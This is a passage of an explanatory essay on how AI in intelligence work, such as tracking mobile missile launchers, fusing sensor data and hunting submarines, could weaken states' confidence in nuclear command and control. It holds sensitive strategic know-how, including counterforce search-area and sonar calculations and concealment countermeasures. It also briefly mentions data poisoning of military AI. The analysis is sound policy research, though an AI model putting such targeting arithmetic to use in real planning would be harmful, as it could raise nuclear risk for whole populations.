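# How AI in Intelligence and Counterintelligence Could Weaken Confidence in Nuclear Command and Control

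## What nuclear command and control does and why confidence in it matters

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and sends or withholds the order. US documents usually call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Deterrence depends on it as much as on the weapons, because a missile poses no threat if its crew cannot receive a launch order.

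Confidence in nuclear command and control is a government's belief that its forces and leaders would survive an attack, that its warnings are true, that its orders would get through, and that nobody has compromised its staff or systems. Armed forces and spy agencies already use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images and combine sensor data, and the same tools could help a rival find a country's missiles, follow its leaders or break into its networks. A government that suspects this has happened may doubt that it could retaliate after an attack, even if the suspicion is wrong. The use of AI in intelligence gets less public attention than the possibility of a machine launching nuclear weapons, a decision that several governments have promised to leave to humans.

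### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

Outsiders know more about the US system than about any other country's. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate that it is made up of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and cites a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernize them from 2025 through 2034.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what these systems would do if an adversary launched ballistic missiles. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would pass the data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; to Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command would then report how confident they were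 that the attack was real. If they were confident enough, and especially if the country was already in a crisis, the president could hear of the attack within minutes of the launch.

Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts would detect intercontinental missiles about ten minutes into their flight. The delay matters because the United States normally looks for two independent sources based on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, before trusting a warning. A president could still decide before the radar data arrived.

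The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, divides warning into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Sensors carry out the surveillance. Correlation combines their data with intelligence on potentially hostile events. The warning step checks whether the data are valid, partly through voice calls to the sensor sites. Assessment estimates the likelihood that an attack is under way and rests in part on the NORAD commander's judgment. Intelligence therefore enters the process well before the president does. An officer who has just read that Russian launchers are leaving their bases will interpret an ambiguous signal differently from one who has not.

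Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the U.S. coast perhaps half that, according to a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority. Some analysts think this would leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the attack warning, review the options and choose one.

Only the U.S. president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide carries a book of prepared options, and a code card proves the president's identity. The Pentagon command center then turns the order into a coded message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which it could send in a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with those in their own safes. Silo missiles could leave about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall them in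 flight. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 silo missiles, and any two crews can launch them, so refusal by the other three would not stop a launch.

If an attack destroyed the fixed command centers, aircraft would take over. One of the E-4B command planes is always ready to take off within minutes from a randomly chosen base. The smaller E-6B can launch silo missiles itself and relay orders to submarines.

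### Always and never

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) refers to the basic requirement for nuclear command and control by its usual name, "always/never." Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the "always" positive control and the "never" negative control.

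Nuclear command and control involves a trade-off between preventing a wrongful launch and ensuring the ability to retaliate. Electronic locks, two-person rules and codes split between officers all guard against a rogue or mistaken launch, but each adds a step that could fail after an attack. Delegation gives subordinates advance authority to launch if the leadership dies or loses contact, which protects retaliation but increases the number of people who could launch wrongly.

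The United States has delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in advance. According to Knight-Boyle, standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson narrowed these orders in 1968. The last formal delegation, which let the NORAD commander use low-yield weapons in air defense under severe restrictions, seems to have ended in 1992. Knight-Boyle treats the practice as over, but an emergency version may survive. Hays describes an officer aboard the airborne command post who can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures if the ground centers stop working. In a related practice, Britain's prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine captains what to do if all communications are lost. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control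 and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended use more likely, even if neither side crosses a declared red line.

The "never" requirement also depends on accurate warnings, and some have been false. A training tape at NORAD in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 each produced false reports of a Soviet attack. In 1983, Soviet satellites produced a false warning of an American attack. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear strategy official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty."

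### What a first strike would have to destroy

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A counterforce strike tries to take that ability away by destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons or the means of commanding them. Its targets include silos, bomber and submarine bases, and command centers. A decapitation strike targets the leaders who could order retaliation, or cuts them off from their forces. First-strike stability exists when neither side would gain enough from striking first to be tempted or frightened into doing so.

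A state that fears losing its weapons on the ground can plan to launch on warning, after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service point to the Cold War false alarms and say that a president without this option would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can always choose to wait, that a president and advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack under today's conditions, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. This reply is weakest in a crisis, when an all-out attack no longer seems far-fetched. It also assumes that enough of the force would survive an attack for the president to be able to wait.

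Nuclear-armed states protect their forces in four main ways.

| Basing | How the force survives | What would defeat it | States that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | Hardened shelters and very fast launch | Accurate warheads, since the locations are known | United States, Russia, China |
| Mobile launchers | Moving and hiding | Continuous tracking | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea |
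| Missile submarines | Staying undetected at sea | Detection, or loss of the radio link | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India |
| Bombers and other aircraft | Taking off before the attack lands | Surprise attack on airfields, or air defenses | United States, Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan |

Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, but analysts think it can deliver them by missile, aircraft and probably submarine. How much a single intelligence breakthrough would matter depends on a country's mix of delivery systems. Britain has only submarines, so a rival able to find the one on patrol would threaten its whole deterrent. North Korea relies heavily on mobile launchers. The United States has no mobile launchers and could lose the secrecy of one part of its force while keeping the others.

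Submarines are the hardest nuclear force to find and communicate with. US submarines receive orders underwater by very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater, because surfacing would give away their position. An E-6B aircraft can transmit these signals from a long trailing wire.

The command systems also differ. The Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* contrasts the decades-old equipment of the United States with China's simpler system, to which Beijing is adding modern technology, and finds North Korea's system hard to assess. Most of what follows about procedure therefore comes from one country and may not apply to others.

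### Four beliefs

To be confident in its nuclear command and control, a government has to believe that its forces and leaders would survive an attack, that its warnings and orders are sound, and that nobody has compromised its people or systems.

Survival of the forces is the only one of these that planners openly quantify. The Department of Defense handbook calculates the expected damage to a target by multiplying four probabilities: that the weapon works, that it survives an enemy strike before launch, that it gets past defenses, and that it does the required damage if it arrives. Because the terms multiply, a rival who halves the chance of survival before launch halves the expected damage, however good the missile is. But the chance of survival depends on what the rival knows, which the weapon's owner can only estimate.

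Leaders matter because a surviving submarine cannot be used to retaliate without a valid order, unless someone has delegated the decision. A person with lawful authority has to survive, along with a working link from that person to the forces.

Keeping warnings and orders reliable is partly an engineering problem and partly a security problem. Using two different kinds of sensor protects well against a single fault, but less well against an intruder who can alter the data after the two data streams are combined. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could disrupt orders or sensor data, but they give no example of this happening.

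The belief that people and systems are uncompromised is the hardest to check, because a good spy or well-hidden malicious code leaves everything looking normal. The other three beliefs also depend on it. A traitor in a submarine headquarters can reveal patrol areas, a hacked phone can reveal a leader's shelter, and an intruder in a warning network can make it show an attack that isn't happening. The United States screens its nuclear personnel for reliability, and its law requires a yearly assessment of whether NC3 can withstand cyberattack, but neither measure can prove that people and systems are uncompromised.

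### The defender's confidence and the attacker's

The defending government estimates whether its command system and forces would work after an attack, while the attacker estimates whether it could stop them from working. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Hersman, Younis and colleagues, 2020) warns that leaders may come to believe either that their own forces are vulnerable to a disarming strike or that they have a chance to disarm another country.

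Attackers and defenders need different levels of certainty, so better tracking of mobile launchers can ruin a defender's confidence in its forces long before it gives an attacker confidence that it can destroy them all. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the rest. Its chance of destroying every launcher is about 36 percent if there are 20 and below 1 percent if there are 100. A cautious attacker would hold back in either case. But a defender with 20 launchers can expect only one to survive on average, and may find that frighteningly few.

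The two estimates can also differ because each side keeps secrets. An attacker with secret access to a command network may feel sure of success while the defender feels safe and takes no precautions. Or a defender may overestimate its rival's abilities. Hersman and colleagues give the example of North Korea, which might treat any US surveillance aircraft in its airspace as a threat to its mobile missiles, whatever the aircraft was doing, and launch them to avoid losing them.

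There is particular reason to doubt an attacker's confidence about command networks. Jones (2019), in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, concludes that preventing a country from using its nuclear forces could limit damage from a strike it was about to make, but could also trigger unexpected action by any forces still able to fire. A crew that loses contact with its commanders still has its weapons, and the attacker may not know what the crew has been ordered to do in that situation.

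### How intelligence is made, and how to spoil it

Both sides produce their estimates through a four-step intelligence process: collection, processing, combination and assessment. AI plays a different role in each step, as does counterintelligence, the work of finding, blocking and misleading other states' spies and technical collection. For example, an intelligence service may want to know where a rival keeps its mobile launchers and whether they are preparing to fire.

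**Collection** gathers raw material, such as satellite images, radar returns, intercepted radio, stolen files and reports from recruited agents. AI can choose where a satellite should look next or guide an uncrewed vehicle into places too dangerous for a crew, though Hersman and colleagues note that a rival will shoot down an uncrewed aircraft more readily than a crewed one. Counterintelligence tries to keep this material from rivals. Crews move launchers when satellites are out of view, signals officers encrypt messages or stop transmitting, and security services vet staff and arrest agents.

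**Processing** turns the raw material into something an analyst can use, for example by picking out vehicles in images or translating intercepted calls. AI has made its clearest gains here. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, credit deep learning with improving the recognition of objects, language and acoustic signatures. Deep learning trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply such tools to surveillance data. An opponent can fool the software with decoys and camouflage, or use data poisoning, which corrupts the data the system learns from so that it makes errors that help the opponent.

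**Combination** joins pieces of information that mean little on their own. A fuel delivery, a cancelled leave and a burst of radio traffic may together show that a launcher is about to move. Months of such information can reveal a pattern of life, a record of routines that helps predict where a unit will be. NORAD's Pathfinder system, which Mishra and Reiner describe, combines data from more than 300 sensors that used to be in separate systems, so operators assess threats faster. The side being watched can defend itself by breaking its routines, or by planting the same false story in several channels so that they seem to confirm one another. The planted story can fool software that gives more weight to claims when several sources agree, unless someone has checked that the sources are independent.

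**Assessment** is the step where analysts decide what the evidence means. Launchers leaving their garrison could be on exercise, hiding because their owner fears an attack, or preparing to attack, and the images may look the same in all three cases. AI can summarize the evidence, propose explanations and estimate their probabilities. It can also cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Hersman and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that leaders may dismiss vital information because they do not trust an unfamiliar source. Counterintelligence at this step targets the analysts' expectations. A service that knows what its rival believes can reinforce that belief, and a spy inside the rival's headquarters can report whether the deception is working.

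## Finding mobile missile launchers on land

Mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, survive by moving and hiding. In peacetime, however, Russia and China keep most of theirs in garrisons, as the blogger pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, and a rival can target a garrison as easily as a silo. The launchers become harder to target when a government orders them out, usually because it fears an attack. The attacker then has to detect vehicles over a large area, identify which are launchers, track them, and get a weapon to the right place before they move on.

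Limits on where launchers can go make them easier to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *DF-21C Missile Deploys to Central China* describes a Chinese launcher that needs solid ground when it fires, because the rocket engine could kick up damaging debris. The crew has to stay on roads or use prepared pads that stand out in satellite images. Support vehicles for targeting, repair and communications have to follow the launcher, so an analyst who misses it may still notice the convoy.

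### What the sensors can detect

Camera satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that they have both for about 30 percent of hours over land, and far fewer in some places and seasons. They also checked a year of hourly weather at four US submarine and bomber bases. Even with constant camera coverage, all four would have been visible at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours.

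No camera is permanently overhead either. The US company Planet's 21 SkySat satellites pass over a given target about six times a day, and Planet plans to raise this to as many as 30. Even 30 passes a day would leave an average gap of 48 minutes, and night and cloud would lengthen the gaps between usable images.

Continuous tracking therefore depends on radar, which works in the dark and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite gathers as it moves, so a small antenna can produce an image as sharp as a much larger one would. It can scan a wide area coarsely or a small area in detail. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by how their motion changes the echo's frequency, so it loses them when they stop. Detecting this change from orbit is hard because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more than a truck's does. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite nevertheless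 detected passenger vehicles moving as slowly as 8 km/h.

In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of a US radar constellation meant to find and track mobile launchers. According to Fetter and Sankaran's summary of the results, the most capable version had 21 satellites. It could have produced one-meter images of a given area 20 to 40 percent of the time and, on the most optimistic assumptions, observed fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time. Building it would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion, and operating it for 20 years would have cost about the same. To raise image coverage to 75 percent, the Pentagon would have needed 88 satellites, and each additional one would have cost about $1 billion. Costs like these had already led Congress to cancel an early Pentagon space-radar program.

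Radar satellites are now much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 of them at $5 million to $10 million each, with a resolution as fine as 25 centimeters. But each one can search only about a hundredth of the area that a satellite in the 2007 study would have covered. Matching one of those satellites would take about 100 ICEYE satellites, which would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the price of searching a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. The main advantage of small satellites is that so many can be deployed, and Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

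The United States and China are both expanding their satellite networks. The US Space Development Agency has begun building a military network of large groups of small satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, was preparing in May 2024 to launch the first phase of a new imaging constellation, according to a SpaceNews headline carried by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. China launched more than 400 satellites in the two years to spring 2024 as part of a push for military surveillance and targeting. These networks are mainly for conventional war, but Fetter and Sankaran warn that they could make a rival worry about its nuclear forces.

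Drones and radio intercepts can fill some of the gaps. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones could keep a persistent watch on launchers while algorithms combined the drones' data with other sources fast enough to track the launchers in near real time. However, surveillance aircraft can't operate over a rival's territory in peacetime, and in wartime they have to survive its air defenses. Groups of satellites can also locate a radio transmitter by triangulation. Launcher crews can respond by using landlines, laser links or very short radio bursts, but a crew that stays off the air is harder for its own commanders to reach.

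### Telling a launcher from a truck

Machine learning is good at recognizing a known type of vehicle in a large number of images. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably already collects more data on launchers than its analysts can review. He added that public images of launchers, many from parades in Beijing, could help train the software. China provided more of these images in 2025, when it paraded what appeared to be a new intercontinental missile, the DF-61, on 16-wheeled launchers, according to Asia Times. Parade images may be of limited help, though, because a launcher under a net in a forest looks rather different.

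The bigger difficulty is that ordinary trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose software examines 300,000 large vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. If it recognizes 95 percent of the launchers and mistakes one ordinary truck in 1,000 for a launcher, it will flag 95 launchers and about 300 trucks. This would be a huge help to an analyst, who would have about 400 vehicles to check instead of 300,000. But the flagged vehicles would still need checking before they could serve as a target list, because about three out of four would be ordinary trucks, and five launchers would be missing.

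Those error rates are invented. Governments don't publish how well their software finds real launchers, and the public studies simulate or assume detection rates. Even a government whose software did well in tests would have reason to distrust the results. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a rival may never use all its countermeasures together in a peacetime exercise, so nobody can be sure how the software would perform against them. In a long conventional war the government could learn from its mistakes, but the run-up to a nuclear war would probably be too short for that.

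*Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that nongovernmental researchers found China's new silo fields in commercial satellite images. But a mobile launcher, unlike a silo, can drive away, so a photograph of it may be useless for targeting within minutes.

### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

Suppose a satellite detects a launcher moving at 40 km/h and then loses it. Thirty minutes later, the launcher may be anywhere within 20 km of where it was last seen, an area of about 1,257 square km. If one nuclear weapon destroys any launcher within 3 km, it covers about 28 square km, so the launcher's possible area is roughly 44 times as large as the area the weapon covers. After only five minutes, the ratio is about 1.2.

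| Time since last sighting | Farthest the launcher could have gone | Area it could be in | Ratio to the area one weapon covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 square km | 1.2 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 square km | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 square km | 44 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,027 square km | 178 |

The ratio equals (speed × delay ÷ lethal radius)², so doubling the delay quadruples it. An attacker would need somewhat more weapons than the table shows to cover the whole circle, because the blasts would have to overlap to leave no gaps. At 44 weapons per launcher, attacking a force of 100 launchers would take at least 4,400 weapons.

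In practice the launcher is probably on a road, and roads take up little of the circle. A searcher who also knows the prepared launch sites and the unit's routines can rule out much of the rest. AI might make its largest difference here. Winter-Levy thinks it could reduce the area an attacker has to bombard by orders of magnitude. Two orders of magnitude would shrink the 1,257 square km to about 13, which a single weapon could cover, though this works only if the prediction is right.

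A mobile launcher can keep moving until the attacking weapon arrives, so spotting it quickly is not enough. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist in Monterey, California, told Inside Science that one challenge is to combine all the satellite data reliably and get it to the people who need it in time to act. AI can shorten that step, but not the attacking missile's flight. Even if detection and decision took no time, the launcher would have 15 to 30 minutes to drive away. To hit a launcher that moves in that time, the attacker needs an aircraft or drone already nearby, or a weapon it can redirect in flight while it keeps tracking the target.

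A searcher can also lose track of a launcher between sightings. If a launcher enters a tunnel with three similar trucks, the searcher has to follow all four vehicles when they come out or guess which one is the launcher. After a few more tunnels and junctions, there may be too many candidates to follow.

### Why finding most launchers is not enough

To escape retaliation, an attacker has to destroy every launcher, or nearly every one, at about the same time. If its chance of destroying each launcher rose from 95 percent, as in the earlier example, to 99 percent, and each outcome were independent of the others, it would still have only about a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100 (0.99 to the 100th power). To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, it would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each.

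Even a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher would be hard to achieve, because it has to cover every step from detection to impact. If the attacker succeeds 99 percent of the time at each of four steps (detecting, identifying, tracking and hitting), its chance of destroying any one launcher is about 96 percent, and its chance of destroying all 100 is about 2 percent.

Treating each launcher's survival as independent is a simplification. A single good decoy design might protect every unit that has it, and a single intercepted movement plan might let the attacker destroy the whole force. For the same average success rate, shared causes like these make total success more likely than the simple calculation implies, but they also make it more likely that a large part of the force survives, and the attacker may not know which will happen until its missiles have landed.

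Timing makes this harder still. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, said an attacker would have to find and destroy all the launchers within minutes or hours, in coordination with strikes on the rest of the country's nuclear forces.

Israel conducted a large hunt for mobile launchers during its 2025 campaign against Iran. According to CSIS, Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and the next waves contained only tens. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's prewar force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. That is a major success against conventional missiles, but the same result against a nuclear force would have left two-thirds of the launchers able to fire. The campaign also depended on years of preparation, including infiltrating the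 Iranian military and smuggling drones into the country, so it is weak evidence of what satellites and software could do without agents on the ground.

### The argument that concealment is failing

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition diverted hundreds of strike sorties to look for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, in what Breaking Defense calls "a largely fruitless effort." For years afterward, people cited the Scud hunt as evidence that mobile launchers were safe. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology has since made it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Their policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists the changes since 1991: better radar satellites, drones, unattended ground sensors, persistent collection of a wider range of signals, and faster delivery of the results to commanders. They conclude that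 survival through concealment "can no longer be assumed."

Lieber and Press still describe finding mobile forces as a major challenge. They expect the most powerful countries to be able to protect their arsenals, but think weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle. In a geospatial analysis, they estimated how much of North Korea's road network remote sensors could watch. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that, as they admit in a footnote, the results do not carry over directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. Ludvik accepts the trend but thinks readers could easily overestimate how exposed launchers are.

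In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Paul Bracken (2026) argues that until quite recently nobody could reliably track mobile targets such as missiles, submarines and leadership groups, but that AI, combined with hacked phones, computer vision, space sensors and drones, now makes it possible to track and destroy them. He compares this to US car insurers' apps, which customers use in return for a discount. The apps record where customers go, how fast they accelerate and how many left turns they make. From these data, the insurer can work out a customer's habits and tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

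The insurance comparison shows how a searcher could identify a launcher by its behavior, without a clear picture of it. A convoy that always refuels at the same depot, or a driver whose phone turns up near the same garrison every Monday, may be enough. But the insurer's customer agrees to install the app and carries the phone everywhere, whereas a missile crew can leave its phones behind. Its commanders can also order it to break its routine when it needs to hide. Bracken's argument is therefore stronger for peacetime, when units follow schedules, than for a crisis.

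The US Army and Marine Corps face a version of the same problem with the non-nuclear missile units they have set up for the Pacific. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats whether those launchers could survive against China's military as an open question. The United States, which has some of the best sensors in the world, does not assume that its own mobile launchers can hide.

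### Nets, tunnels and dummy trucks

Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear scientist, reached the opposite conclusion from Bracken in *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis that modeled the search in detail. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran repeated random simulations to see how often they would detect launchers. The thesis then modeled the searcher's uncertainty about each launcher's position and worked out how an attacker would cover the possible area with weapons, for both a major and a lesser nuclear opponent. MacDonald found that tracking would require 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that countermeasures that were cheap or already available could still defeat it.

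The essay by pimpale predicts that AI-assisted engineering could make such systems cheaper by orders of magnitude, perhaps by the mid-2030s. This would affect MacDonald's conclusion less than it might seem, because the conclusion depends mainly on the countermeasures. Cheaper satellites still couldn't see through a tunnel roof. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a 2023 talk, MacDonald added that other scholars implicitly assume crews will operate their launchers badly, and that simple changes in how they operate would be enough to make the launchers survivable.

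Many of these changes need little technology. Crews can move in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud and stop under bridges or in tunnels. Their government can stretch netting over sections of road, which hides both the launcher and its movements. It can also send out dummy launchers. If each of 100 launchers has three convincing dummies, the attacker has to track and perhaps strike 400 vehicles, and will be less sure that any launcher it detects is real.

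A launcher can also be disguised as something ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a program to develop an intercontinental missile carried in a vehicle that would look identical to a common semi-truck and weigh about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran say that even the best satellite images would not have been enough to tell it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other semi-trucks on Soviet roads. A defender might also tamper with the detection software.

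Driving faster helps the launcher because the search area grows with the square of its speed. After half an hour at 60 km/h, the launcher in the earlier example could be anywhere in an area 100 times as large as one weapon covers, compared with 44 times at 40 km/h. This assumes good roads and a vehicle that can sustain that speed while carrying a large missile.

In a crisis, a government could attack the satellites to open gaps in coverage and move its launchers through them. Lalwani calls this provocative and less likely in peacetime. Such attacks are also becoming less effective. Fetter and Sankaran argue that large constellations in low orbit can keep working after losing some satellites, and that their owners can replace the missing ones quickly. Destroying three satellites would leave a large gap in a constellation of 20 but have little effect on one of 1,000.

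The searcher can respond to each of these measures. Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), written for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, describes the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other. The disagreement is largely about which side adapts faster. According to pimpale, a country with a large enough lead in AI could improve its search methods faster than the defender could respond, and might be ready to disarm a rival two to five years after gaining that lead. But pimpale also accepts that defenders can add tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. The defender also knows where its launchers are and can test its concealment against its own sensors, while the attacker has no comparable way to rehearse.

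### China's launchers and a low standard for deterrence

China is the hardest case to judge because its force is less exposed than North Korea's but smaller than Russia's. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) found that China's DF-31 mobile missiles were not guaranteed to survive, given the size of the US arsenal. Li also doubted that the space radar then under discussion could track them persistently if China took fairly simple countermeasures.

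*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) calculates how China's nuclear forces would have fared against a Soviet first strike in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in every case, yet for decades Beijing treated its small force as an adequate deterrent. Wu infers that China has a very low standard for what deters. Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), calls the underlying idea first-strike uncertainty: China doesn't have to be sure it could retaliate, as long as the attacker can't be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. That uncertainty still has to be high enough to deter an attack, and better tracking of mobile launchers could reduce it.

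The CSIS analysis applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a larger force in 2035. It assumes that China would move its mobile intercontinental missiles to underground sites in a crisis. If the United States struck in peacetime, with the launchers still in their garrisons, very few would survive. If it struck in the 2030s with the launchers on high alert, at most 22 would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them. These figures depend on assumed detection rates and on continued improvement in US surveillance. The analysis warns that it would be dangerous for Washington to try to exploit this advantage, because the strike would use too many of the warheads the United States needs to deter Russia and because US aircraft could not reliably wait over Chinese territory for a launcher to appear.

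Thirty large warheads could still devastate American cities, which by Wu's standard should be more than enough to deter. But advocates of stronger US missile defenses want future systems to stop attacks of about that size. A Chinese planner who believes those defenses might work has to subtract the warheads they could stop from the number that would survive a first strike. China could therefore lose confidence in its mobile missiles even if American satellites can never find them all.

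## Finding missile submarines at sea

Missile submarines are harder to find than mobile launchers because the satellites that search for vehicles can't detect objects deep underwater. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. The very low frequencies that carry launch orders can reach a submarine a little below the surface, but radar uses much higher frequencies, which fade within centimeters. Sound travels well in water, so navies search mainly by listening.

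Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener, but it shows only the direction of the noise, so the listener has to maneuver to work out the distance. Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and times the echo, which gives the distance and works even against a silent submarine. However, the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the sender can detect the echo, and can steer clear. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, finds that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking as submarines get quieter, which makes active sonar more important. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

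### The sonar equation

Engineers estimate whether passive sonar will detect a submarine with this equation:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SE, signal excess | The margin by which the signal exceeds what the sonar needs. At zero, the chance of detection is by convention 50 percent. |
| SL, source level | How loud the submarine is, adjusted to a distance of 1 meter |
| TL, transmission loss | How much the sound weakens on its way to the listener |
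| NL, noise level | Background noise from ships, waves and animals |
| AG, array gain | How much a group of underwater microphones improves the signal relative to the noise |
| DT, detection threshold | The ratio of signal to noise that the processor needs before it reports a detection |

Every term is in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a tenfold change in power and 6 dB is about a fourfold change. The detection threshold depends partly on how many false alarms the operators will tolerate.

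If sound spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the transmission loss is 20 log₁₀ r, with r the distance in meters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the source level is 120 dB, the noise level 70 dB, the array gain 20 dB and the threshold 10 dB. The sound can then lose 60 dB before the signal excess falls to zero, which happens at 1,000 meters. If better processing lowers the threshold by 6 dB, the sound can lose 66 dB and the detection range doubles to about 2,000 meters. If the submarine then becomes 6 dB quieter, the range falls back to 1,000 meters.

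Ocean conditions often matter more than either improvement. Stefanick cites measurements off the Chinese island of Hainan in which a small change of direction altered transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. A 20 dB difference changes range tenfold under spherical spreading. Background noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea north of Russia, it has recently risen by about 10 dB a decade as shipping has grown. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is reducing acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

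Depth also affects how far sound carries. In deep water, layers of different temperature and pressure can trap sound in a channel, which carries it much farther than if it spread equally in all directions. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a paper on finding hidden computing sites by their hum, describes a listening system that can use this channel to detect less than one watt of sound at several hundred kilometers. For a site in water 35 meters deep, the paper estimates that a listening buoy would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km.

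### Searching a million square kilometers

A searcher who doesn't know where a moving submarine is can estimate the chance of finding it with the random-search formula:

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

W is the width of the strip the searcher covers, v is the searcher's speed, t is the search time and A is the area in which the submarine might be. The chance of finding the submarine never reaches 100 percent, because it may move into water the searcher has already covered.

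An attack submarine searching a strip 20 km wide at 10 km/h would sweep 48,000 square km in ten days. If the missile submarine could be anywhere in one million square km, the chance of detection would be about 5 percent. Doubling the strip's width, which would take a 6 dB gain under spherical spreading, would raise this to about 9 percent. With the original sonar, reaching a 95 percent chance would take about 624 days.

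Knowing roughly where to look helps much more. If the searcher narrowed the area to 100,000 square km, the same ten-day search with the original sonar would have a 38 percent chance of success. A satellite photograph that shows when the submarine left port could therefore help more than a large improvement in sonar, provided the search starts soon enough. But if the searcher is only 70 percent sure the submarine is in the smaller area, the chance falls to about 27 percent.

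Stefanick uses the same model to estimate how a US campaign against five Russian or Chinese missile submarines might go. Ten US attack submarines search, two for each target, and they already know each target's 600,000 square km patrol area. The chance that they have detected all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180 days. These assumptions favor the hunters, since they include no false alarms or countermeasures. An attacker that needs to destroy all five at about the same time would also have to keep following the first submarine it found while it looked for the others.

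### What AI can add

AI could help submarine hunters sort through sonar data. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert quoted in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024), argues that they have enough good sensors but that the data is too plentiful and messy for people to manage.

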